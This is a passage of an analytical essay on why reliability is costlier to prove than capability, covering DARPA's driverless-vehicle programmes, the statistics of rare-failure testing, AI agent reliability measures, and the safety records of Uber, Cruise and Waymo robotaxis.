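Through these programmes, DARPA paid for unrehearsed tests in the same period, and for PerceptOR it counted emergency stops. This is strong evidence that promises of driverless vehicles did not lead the agency to pay only for shows. Kelly and colleagues, who built one of the systems, say their new methods were "driven by the quest for reliable operation", which suggests that counting failures influenced what the researchers worked on.

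The races still appealed more to researchers. Stanford's team, led by Sebastian Thrun, left LAGR after the first phase to concentrate on DARPA's competitions. It was only one team out of eight, and it had already won $2 million by racing, but its choice is easy to understand because the races brought more public attention. Hardly anyone outside robotics has heard of PerceptOR's 22-fold reduction in emergency stops, though it was arguably as great an advance as anything in the desert races.

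### Who used the results

The competitions most clearly benefited the commercial car industry. After the races, Thrun and Chris Urmson worked on Google's car project. Shift Magazine (2019) credits the competitions with helping to get commercial work on self-driving started.

The most useful piece of hardware came from Team DAD, of Morgan Hill, California, which finished twelfth in 2005 after covering 26 miles. Its vehicle carried a spinning sensor with 64 lasers that measured distances in every direction many times a second. The team's founders ran Velodyne, then a loudspeaker maker, and the company developed the design into the sensor that most of the 2007 finishers and later Google used. Judges who funded teams by finishing position would probably have missed the device, and DARPA's report in early 2006 mentioned it only briefly, as something the team hoped to sell to the military.

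The Grand Challenges are a good argument for open competitions, since 160 of the 195 applicants in 2005 had not entered the year before. It is harder to show that the self-driving car industry would not have developed without them. Carnegie Mellon had been building self-driving vehicles since the 1980s, and cheaper computers would have helped everyone. DARPA conceded in 2014 that the effects were not easy to quantify.

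The military got less from the races, although they were meant to serve it. DARPA had chosen the 2005 route to represent a resupply mission, at a time when insurgents were attacking American supply convoys in Iraq. Oshkosh quickly fitted its race technology to an Army cargo truck and demonstrated the truck in January 2006, but driverless trucks never reached the battlefield in Iraq or Afghanistan, according to Versprille in *Army still determining best Use for driverless vehicles*. Bryan McVeigh, an Army project manager, told Versprille that "we haven't proved that the juice is worth the squeeze yet".

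Years after the races, McVeigh wanted proof that the technology was mature before the Army committed shrinking funds to it, so the races had evidently not shown the Army what it needed to know about reliability. Budget cuts and the Army's uncertainty about what it wanted the vehicles to do also explain part of the delay. By 2019 Oshkosh had put TerraMax aside for a more modest scheme, in which driverless trucks follow one with a human driver.

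### RACER and the original promise

In January 2026 DARPA announced in *RACER's finish line* (2026) that the promise of the Grand Challenge was "being fulfilled 20 years later". The statement was about Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), a programme begun in 2021 that produced software able to drive any suitably equipped vehicle off-road without satellite positioning or a map made in advance. According to SIGNAL Media, autonomous military driving off-road had fallen behind autonomous driving on roads because roads are far more orderly and predictable than open country.

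The evidence in the statement is mostly a series of events. In October 2025, Army engineers at Fort Hood used a RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. In November, soldiers at the National Training Center sent smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a live exercise against other troops. One sergeant said the system was "working very well for what we need it to". DARPA also says adapting the software to new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks.

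Whether RACER fulfils the original promise depends on what the promise was. It is far from the 2015 goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned. DARPA told Congress that the 2005 finishers had already met a more modest goal by showing that a vehicle could cross rugged country by itself at a useful speed. The fairest test is probably DARPA's longer-term aim, described in 2014, of vehicles that could replace people in dangerous operations. By that standard RACER has made real progress. Its vehicles choose their own way across difficult ground, which Stanley did not have to do, and in exercises they face unpredictable demands from soldiers instead of a course planned by race organisers.

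The statement is much weaker on reliability. It says the vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention but gives no number of runs, failures or emergency stops. RACER may well have recorded all of these in its eight experiments, but without the figures an outsider cannot compare its reliability with that of PerceptOR, whose testers published such figures 19 years earlier.

One of the statement's main claims, that the vehicles need no "babysitter" and free soldiers for other work, depends on how often someone has to intervene. A robot that needs rescuing every few miles will occupy somebody's attention for most of the day. Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University, told FedScoop for an article about the 2021 defence bill that unmanned vehicles can merely shift the burden of supervision from a commander to lower-ranking soldiers.

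The statement is also meant to bring in the next round of funding, as the courtyard display of 2005 was. It ends by recommending the technology to private equity firms and names two companies that grew out of the research, Field AI and Overland AI.

Some of that money has arrived. In June 2026 the Marine Corps awarded a $20 million production contract for autonomous ground vehicles, apparently involving Overland AI. *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (Seck, 2026) describes the contract as the first of its kind, and *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production* (Williams, 2026) reports that the vehicles are for air-defence units. A production contract is better evidence of demand than another demonstration, though $20 million is a small sum for the Pentagon.

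The Army's record is less encouraging. It planned a family of robotic combat vehicles, including a 20-to-30-ton model meant to be as hard to destroy as a crewed vehicle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*. It cancelled the programme and in August 2025 asked companies for a commercial alternative, according to Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort*.

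The war in Ukraine may do more to put ground robots into service than the 2015 goal did. Croxton (2026) writes in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* that the Pentagon is starting to use them more widely, as Ukraine does, although many American models are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys. An army can use expendable robots even if they fail fairly often. The vehicle at Fort Hood, which was handling explosives alongside American soldiers, would need to fail far less often.

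## Why reliability costs more to prove than capability costs to show

One successful run at Fort Hood was enough to prove that a driverless vehicle can clear a path through a minefield. Whether or not funders cared about publicity, testers would have to run the vehicle many times to show that it rarely fails, and the rarer the failures, the more runs they would need.

### What a clean run proves

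Suppose a car has the same small chance, p, of failing in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is then

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

A clean run does not prove that p is zero, but it makes high values of p hard to believe. Statisticians commonly reject any failure rate that would have given the car less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean run. The highest rate they cannot reject is the one that makes this chance exactly 5 per cent:

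p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Stanford's car, Stanley, drove all 132 miles of the 2005 race. By the statistical rule of three, which divides three by the number of miles driven without a failure, the race alone could not rule out with 95% confidence a car that broke down every 44 miles on average.

Even that is generous to Stanley, since people singled it out only after it had won. If each of the 23 starters had had one chance in 20 of finishing, there would still have been a 69 per cent chance of at least one finisher. But the chance of five cars finishing, as five did, would have been less than one in 100, so at least some of the cars must have been better than that. Stanford's engineers could also judge Stanley by their months of test drives.

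### Deaths on the road

The same formula gives far larger numbers for deaths. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, gives the same figure and calculates that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

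They also worked out the distances for less serious events and for two harder questions.

| What testers want to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if the cars have a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
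| The rate is 20 per cent better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Proving a 20 per cent improvement takes about 40 times as many miles as the perfect record in the first row, because a car only somewhat safer than a person is unlikely to have a perfect record. In 275 million miles, human drivers would have about three fatalities and the safer car about 2.4. The safer car would have only about a 9 per cent chance of having none.

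Testers therefore have to count deaths and compare totals, which vary by chance. If H is the human death rate and A is the improvement, the distance they need is

miles = (1 − A) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (A² × H)

The 1.645 limits the risk of calling a car safer when it isn't, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. Without the 0.842, the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but the test would miss a real improvement half the time. Because A is squared, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance. Detecting a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the 100 cars. Even in the 20 per cent case, the safer fleet would have about 99 deaths during the test, against about 124 for human drivers over the same distance.

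These figures are optimistic in some ways. They treat the human death rate as fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The journal version of the study, *Driving to safety*, adds that engineers will probably change the cars during years of testing, which may require even more test miles. It also discloses that Kalra's spouse was a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. A company that wanted to release its cars early might welcome the conclusion that nobody can prove them safe first, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

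Large reductions in common events take far fewer miles to prove. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles driven by Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a few million miles would have been enough to detect a difference that big.

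### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Someone who tests a machine several times can report whether it ever succeeded or whether it always did. If each run has a chance p of success and the runs are independent, then over k runs

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that rebooks a flight successfully 70 per cent of the time. In three tries, it has about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once and a 34.3 per cent chance of succeeding every time. More tries raise the first figure and lower the second. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports that a model solved 93.89 per cent of one set of business tasks at least once in 20 tries, but solved 17.60 per cent all 20 times.

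A high score for succeeding at least once is still useful to developers. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that it reveals solutions a model can produce but doesn't produce consistently, which further training might make more common. The score does not predict how well that training will work.

The qualifying event for the 2005 race provides a check on real machines. Of the 43 teams, 23 finished at least one run and five completed all three. Suppose that all the teams were equally good and that each made three independent runs. Then

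1 − (1 − p)³ = 23/43, so p ≈ 0.23

43 × p³ ≈ 0.5

On these assumptions, the expected number of teams completing all three runs is about 0.5, and the chance of five or more doing so is less than one in 5,000. The obvious explanation is that some teams were much better than others. For example, five teams that almost always finished and 38 that finished 19 per cent of their runs would produce both of the observed counts. Other mixtures would fit too, since two counts are not enough to determine how good each team was. But an average for the whole field would clearly have been a poor estimate of the best vehicles' reliability. DARPA also found that results in qualifying and in the race were highly correlated, which suggests that the differences between teams persisted from one to the other.

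The model has other weaknesses. DARPA offered each team "three or more" runs, so some may have had extra chances to finish one. Teams also worked more than 12 hours a day on repairs, so a vehicle's condition could change between runs. An unrepaired fault could spoil all three runs, even for a team as skilled as the rest. The counts rule out equal teams with independent runs, but they don't show how much of the discrepancy came from skill and how much from faults that carried over.

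AI agents show a similar pattern, with easy and hard tasks in place of strong and weak teams. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding that when agents attempted the same task repeatedly, they either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. A model that succeeds on half its tasks may therefore be reliable on some and nearly always fail on others, and a user who knows which are which can get much better results than the average suggests.

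### Long tasks

A machine that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only about an even chance of finishing a 69-step task that a single failure would ruin, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. To finish 99 per cent of such tasks, it could fail only about once in 7,000 steps.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied this idea to results from METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI models. Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. On this assumption, an agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of nine minutes or less.

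Multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimates how often an agent finishes a task if it can correct its errors or if its errors cluster. An agent that makes mistakes on 1 per cent of steps, but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, has an effective failure rate of 0.1 per cent per step and finishes 93 per cent of the 69-step tasks. If an agent instead misreads its instructions on 1 per cent of tasks, gets every step of those wrong and makes no other mistakes, it succeeds on 99 per cent of steps and 99 per cent of whole tasks.

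Long tasks can also be harder than the multiplication suggests. In four experiments on an artificial task, Zhao asked two AI models for either a short series of steps or one twice as long. Accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer version every time, mostly because the prompt contained longer lists. A failure rate from short tests may therefore be too low for long tasks, at least for some models.

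In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had convinced Ord that agents become less likely to fail as a task continues. Zhao objects that the data cannot show this, because METR compares short tasks with different, longer ones. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the overall failure rate can appear to decline even if it is constant or rising within every task. Ord had raised a similar possibility in a 2025 footnote.

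In the first 30 miles of the 2005 race, for example, the field lost one vehicle for every 35 miles driven. After that it lost one for every 155 miles. Losses slowed because the weaker vehicles had dropped out. The vehicles had hardly become more reliable since the morning, and the course ended with a steep and dangerous pass, so easier terrain probably doesn't explain the change.

This dispute matters for anyone who hopes to avoid expensive testing by extrapolating from a 50 per cent success rate. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, yet the task length for 99 per cent success is a twentieth as long on one curve as on the other.

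### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, explained why driverless cars have taken so long in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Around 2014 he had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car and thought the technology was very close. But a demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has only reached what he calls the first nine. The second nine is 99 per cent, the third is 99.9 per cent, and "every single nine is a constant amount of work". He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in five years.

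If this is right, removing 90 per cent of the remaining failures takes as much work as removing the first 90 per cent. That would explain why people who see a good demonstration so often expect a product too soon. However, by the formula for clean runs, proving each additional nine of reliability takes about ten times as many runs as proving the one before.

| Success rate per run | Clean runs needed to show it (95 per cent confidence) | Runs in a row with even odds of no failure |
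|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 29 | 7 |
| 99 per cent | 299 | 69 |
| 99.9 per cent | 2,995 | 693 |
| 99.99 per cent | 29,956 | 6,931 |

This also casts some doubt on the claim that each nine takes the same amount of engineering work. Engineers have to find a fault before they can fix it, and when failures are ten times rarer, it takes about ten times as much driving to see the same number. The work could still stay constant if a growing fleet of customers' cars recorded failures cheaply, or if one fix removed many kinds of failure at once.

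Karpathy's evidence is also rather thin. It is one person's recollection, uncertain about whether the number was two or three, and it does not specify what the nines measure. A car that gets through 99 per cent of miles without trouble gets through only about 90 per cent of ten-mile trips without trouble, so it has two nines per mile but one per trip.

Ord's constant-rate model gives the argument some independent support. METR had found that the length of task AI agents could complete was doubling every seven months. If the failure rate halves every seven months, each extra nine takes a little under two years, which is close to Karpathy's pace at Tesla. The match may be a coincidence, and faster doubling would make each nine arrive sooner. If companies spend more every year, each nine may also take more work even when it takes the same time. Ord later changed his mind, which weakens the comparison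 further.

Patel doubted that the analogy with cars applies to AI agents, suggesting that much of the delay with cars came from teaching them to perceive the world and use common sense, which newer models already do to some extent. Karpathy was not fully convinced but agreed that software is far easier to change than anything physical. Karpathy also limited the argument to work where mistakes have serious consequences. A person who asks an agent for a rough draft may be happy with one nine, while a bank that lets an agent move money needs many more.

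Evidence on AI so far suggests that reliability needs separate work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

### A funder with one year to report

A demonstration suits an annual report because it has a date and a clear result. DARPA described the 2005 race in a report for a single fiscal year, and could state that five vehicles had finished.

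Improvements in reliability are also easy to show while a machine still fails often. PerceptOR could show a steep fall in emergency stops with only 130 kilometres of driving, because there were plenty of stops to count. Improvements are harder to show once failures are rare. Suppose a programme has the budget for 3,000 test runs a year and its engineers cut the failure rate from one in 10,000 runs to one in 100,000. The chance of a year with no failures rises only from 74 to 97 per cent, so the funder may well report "no failures in 3,000 runs" both before and after a tenfold improvement. The programme would need a much larger testing budget to show the difference, at a point when the machine already looks finished to everyone else.

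A funder in this position has good reason to pay for a new ability instead, even if it cares about safety and nobody has made any grand promises. This weakens the inference, drawn from the history of autonomous vehicles, that a budget full of demonstrations reflects only a taste for spectacle. It may also reflect the cost of measuring rare failures. But when failures are common enough to count cheaply, that cost doesn't explain why a funder does not count them or leaves the counts out of its reports.

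### Cheaper evidence

Other industries demand more reliability than trials alone could prove. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the formula for clean runs, showing that an aircraft meets this target would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft. Kalra and Paddock likewise concluded that developers would need to supplement road tests with simulation, accelerated testing and pilot studies, and that some uncertainty would remain.

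Evidence gathered before the road tests can reduce the mileage needed, but only for an assessor who trusts it. Xingyu Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how the mileage depends on that trust. Suppose an assessor is already 90 per cent confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because it has a simple backup system that engineers have checked thoroughly. Even under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief, 69 million miles without a death are enough to make the assessor 95 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure.

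The reason is easiest to see in betting odds. Confidence of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1, which only have to about double to reach 19 to 1, or 95 per cent. From 10 per cent, the odds have to rise 171-fold to reach the same level. The saving of about 200 million miles therefore depends entirely on whether the 90 per cent was justified, and a company that wants to launch its cars has an interest in claiming that it was.

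Simulation is one source of such confidence. By 2020, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Engineers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times in simulation without hurting anyone. But a simulated road contains only what somebody recorded or thought to include, and engineers learn much less from a thousand versions of one junction than from a thousand different junctions. The Autonomous Land Vehicle's first road-finding program had similar trouble when it left the laboratory.

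Near misses and minor accidents are more common than deaths, so testers can measure them much sooner. American roads have about 70 reported injuries for every death, so a fleet needs about one-seventieth as many miles to show that its injury rate is acceptable as it needs for its death rate. To infer the death rate from injuries, though, testers must assume that driverless cars have the same ratio of injuries to deaths as human drivers. That assumption may not hold, because a car could avoid nearly all minor collisions and still occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian while travelling at high speed.

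How often safety drivers take over is an even less certain guide to safety. Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue against using the trend in these takeovers to support safety claims, though they find it useful for planning. A company could halve its takeovers without preventing any deaths, by fixing a common, harmless fault, choosing easier roads, or telling its drivers to wait longer before they grab the wheel.

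**Staged deployment** means releasing a machine first where failures are rare or mild, then expanding as the evidence improves. Customers' payments then help fund the test miles. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo is adding about 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, it drives RAND's 275 million miles in under a year and a half. But this evidence is collected after release, while passengers and passers-by bear the risk.

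A good record also does not automatically carry over to the next stage. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and is about to enter another. The car needs about 19 million more miles without a death if the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the second city is no more dangerous for it, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80 per cent sure. The same calculation applies to a major software update, which is a problem for companies that update their software often.

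**A safety case** is a written argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. It can combine all the other kinds of evidence, and its writers have to state their assumptions, which lets critics check them. One wrong assumption can still invalidate the argument. If a car's main system and its backup each miss one obstacle in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only once in 100 million times. If both rely on one camera and low sun blinds it, the true figure could be close to one in 10,000. The writers usually work for the company that built the car, so the safety case needs a reviewer with the time and data to check it and the authority to reject it.

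## Commercial investment and the path to driverless service, 2009–2026

After DARPA's last race in 2007, companies took over most of the funding for driverless cars. Google started its project in 2009 with veterans of the Grand Challenges and kept it quiet until 2010, when the *New York Times* reported that Google's cars were driving themselves in traffic. In *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*, Rinehart (2024) credits that news with starting the commercial race, which car makers, taxi firms and chip makers joined over the next few years.

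Estimates of how much they spent vary widely. Rinehart repeats a late-2022 estimate of at least $160 billion without naming its source, which remains unclear. Even the totals attributed to McKinsey differ. Hot Air (2022) quotes a *Bloomberg Businessweek* article that credits the consultancy with a figure of "something like $100 billion", while The Daily Upside credits it with $200 billion by 2021. McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* gives $231 billion of disclosed investment since 2010.

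Totals like these can include much more than research. Brookings, a think tank, added up more than 160 investments, partnerships and takeovers and reached about $80 billion. Ausick (2017), in *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years*, notes that the chip maker Qualcomm's planned $47 billion purchase of NXP, which sold chips for all kinds of cars, made up more than half of a total that size. Qualcomm abandoned the purchase in 2018.

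Spending on development was much smaller. *Apple and Its Rivals Have Spent $16 Billion on Self-Driving Cars* reports an estimate by the news site The Information that 30 companies had spent at least $16 billion, about half of it by Waymo, Uber and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. That is a tenth of Rinehart's figure, but more than 1,000 times what DARPA spent on the 2005 race.

### Dated forecasts

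Companies raised this money while announcing when the cars would arrive. Rinehart collects many of the forecasts, and a few can be compared with what happened.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2013 | Self-driving Teslas by 2016 | Tesla removed the safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026 |
| General Motors | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019 | GM did not build them, and stopped funding robotaxis in 2024 |
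| Ford | The same by 2021 | Ford withdrew from its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, about 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars within five years | Lyft closed its own project in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals in "probably two years" | Tesla's Cybercab began service in about September 2026 |

An announcement could attract money by persuading shareholders that a company would own part of an enormous market. According to Claims Journal (2020), Cruise's chief executive put the United States market at $1 trillion. Some analysts valued Waymo at more than $100 billion when it had about 1,500 paying users in suburban Phoenix and its cars usually carried a safety driver. That is roughly $67 million per user, so the analysts were basing their valuations on the business they expected Waymo to build.

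Announcements also put pressure on rivals. BMW and Daimler, longtime competitors, pooled their work, and Ford and Volkswagen both backed Argo AI. The timing of these alliances is consistent with a fear of being left behind, though sharing the cost of a difficult project would have been sensible anyway.

Demonstrations helped too, including at least one that was misleading. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car that seemed to be driving itself. According to Rinehart, a former Tesla engineer later testified that he had helped stage the video with Musk's full knowledge. Rinehart adds that the car crashed.

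A company could miss a deadline and keep its investors. Tesla promised full self-driving by the end of 2019, then moved the deadline back a year, while its share price rose on optimism about its technology. Valuations fell after the boom peaked in about 2021. Fortune (2022) reports that 14 autonomous-driving companies that had recently gone public had lost 81 per cent of their value on average. Velodyne, whose laser sensor originated in the desert races, had lost 95 per cent.

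Pessimists were not much better at predicting the timing. In *Where to Next?*, Weber (2019) judged that general-purpose driverless cars "remain over the horizon". Less than a year later, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public. Anthony Levandowski, who had built the Prius that delivered a pizza in 2008, says in The Week's *Tech leaders promised we'd be riding in driverless vehicles by now* that hardly any other industry had invested so much in research and "delivered so little". Waymo now gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as two years earlier, according to the industry group NetChoice.

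### Miles between interventions

The rides and test miles that outsiders could count mostly measured the size of a company's operation. The only standardised public figures on performance came from California, which since 2014 has required companies to report each "disengagement" in testing, when the automatic system switches off or the safety driver takes over. In 2019, according to Claims Journal, Waymo averaged 13,219 miles between disengagements, Cruise 12,221, the start-up Zoox about 1,700 and Apple about 118.

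Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, calls comparing companies by these numbers "worse than meaningless" in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, because a company can improve its rate by driving easy freeway miles in California and doing its real testing elsewhere. Suppose a car needs help once every 100 miles in the city and once every 10,000 miles on the freeway. After 10,000 city miles, it averages 100 miles per intervention. If the company then adds 90,000 freeway miles without changing the car, the average rises to 917.

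The count also treats every intervention alike. In IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Smith asks whether Waymo's car could have pulled over safely by itself when its system handed control to the driver. A car that could have is much safer than one that would have hit something, but each case adds one to the total. Chris Urmson, who had moved from Google to run Aurora, told Claims Journal that the measure puts pressure on safety drivers when they should be thinking only about the road.

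California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that the reports leave out simulation, private roads, other states and all commercial service. The omission of commercial service is perhaps the most serious weakness, because that is where the public most needs the reports. The miles reported fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, and SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* attributes this mainly to Waymo's shift from testing to carrying customers.

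The companies complained loudly about the reports. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, thought some of their objections "disingenuous" because they weren't explaining their interventions properly either. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) agreed that the figures were not designed for comparing companies, and in 2026 it adopted rules to replace them. Companies must now report system failures and stranded vehicles in both testing and service, and hard braking in testing. The proposal defined hard braking as losing at least 3 metres per second of speed while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. Sensors can measure this regardless of what the safety driver decides.

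### Uber in Arizona

Uber tested heavily in Arizona, which did not require companies to publish records of safety drivers' interventions. In March 2018 one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching television on her phone.

National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. The company had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had programmed that system to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

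Uber therefore relied on the safety driver to catch whatever the software missed. Yet it had cut the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the recordings from inside the cars, which could have shown that a driver was not watching the road. The self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the immediate cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. It also criticised Arizona's weak oversight.

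A better perception system might have saved Herzberg, but so might ordinary safety management, which would have cost far less than the research. This is good evidence that a company with billions of dollars could underfund routine safety work. Uber improved its procedures after the crash but never launched a driverless service. It gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, when the pandemic put pressure on it to cut costs.

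### Cruise in San Francisco

In 2019, Cruise's intervention rate was almost as good as Waymo's. In 2022, Cruise recalled all of its self-driving vehicles after one had trouble with a left turn and contributed to a crash that injured two people. A spokesman said the recall would not change its operations, and Cruise planned to expand to Austin and Phoenix that year. In the article that Hot Air quotes, he said, "We've moved the timeline to the left," meaning that the company was ahead of schedule.

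On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her before stopping. The Cruise car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, but the engineers had designed this safety feature on the assumption that the car would correctly locate the other party.

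In meetings with regulators the next day, Cruise employees played a video of the crash but did not point out the dragging, which they knew about. Connection problems may have kept some of the officials from seeing that part of the video. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

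That December GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and did not blame the crash. But the suspension had kept Cruise from running a driverless service in its main market for more than a year while Waymo continued to grow, so the crash and Cruise's handling of it probably contributed to the decision.

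### Waymo's crash record

Waymo expanded more slowly. It gave what it called the first fully driverless ride on public roads in 2015 but did not open a driverless service to the public until October 2020. It now operates in 15 American cities. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) describes its approach to each new place as closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads.

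Waymo regularly publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

1. Waymo counts the crashes it has to report to the federal government, whoever was at fault, and divides them by its mileage.
2. It works out the same rates for human drivers from police reports and traffic estimates in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two drivers hit each other, both have had a crash, and counting only one event would make people look safer than they are.
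3. It adjusts the human rates towards the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes.
4. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. It makes no such correction for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
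| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

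The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, but 88 rear-end crashes, against an expected 169. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so it does not show how often the Waymo was the car in front.

Waymo stands to gain from these results, but it publishes the data behind them. The independent study mentioned earlier, which covered about 50 million miles, also found far fewer crashes. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. The reduction was still 90 per cent when the comparison was with newer cars, so modern safety equipment does not explain much of the gap.

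The pressure group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety makes a weak objection when it says that Waymo's mileage is a minute fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. The uncertainty depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo's own cars have had, and a pollster does not need a larger sample merely because a country has more people. The objection would have had some force in 2023. Waymo (2023) announced an 85 per cent reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, but at the rate Rinehart gives for that study, the figure rested on about three crashes.

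The comparison has more serious limits. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately. It has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that distance is enough only for a fleet with no deaths. Waymo also pools data from all its software versions, which makes the average more precise but could hide a recent update that made the cars worse. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven few freeway miles.

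### Recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in 2025. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), California's DMV called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and barred it until Waymo could show it had fixed the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

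Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles twice, once for problems with closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed the hand-signal update on 6 November but was still working on the freeway fix two weeks later.

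Waymo's incidents in construction zones injured nobody, so they would not appear in a table of injuries. A crash rate can miss dangerous behaviour that, by luck, has not yet caused a crash. The DMV instead based its decision on the repeated behaviour, which was reasonable with workers on the road.

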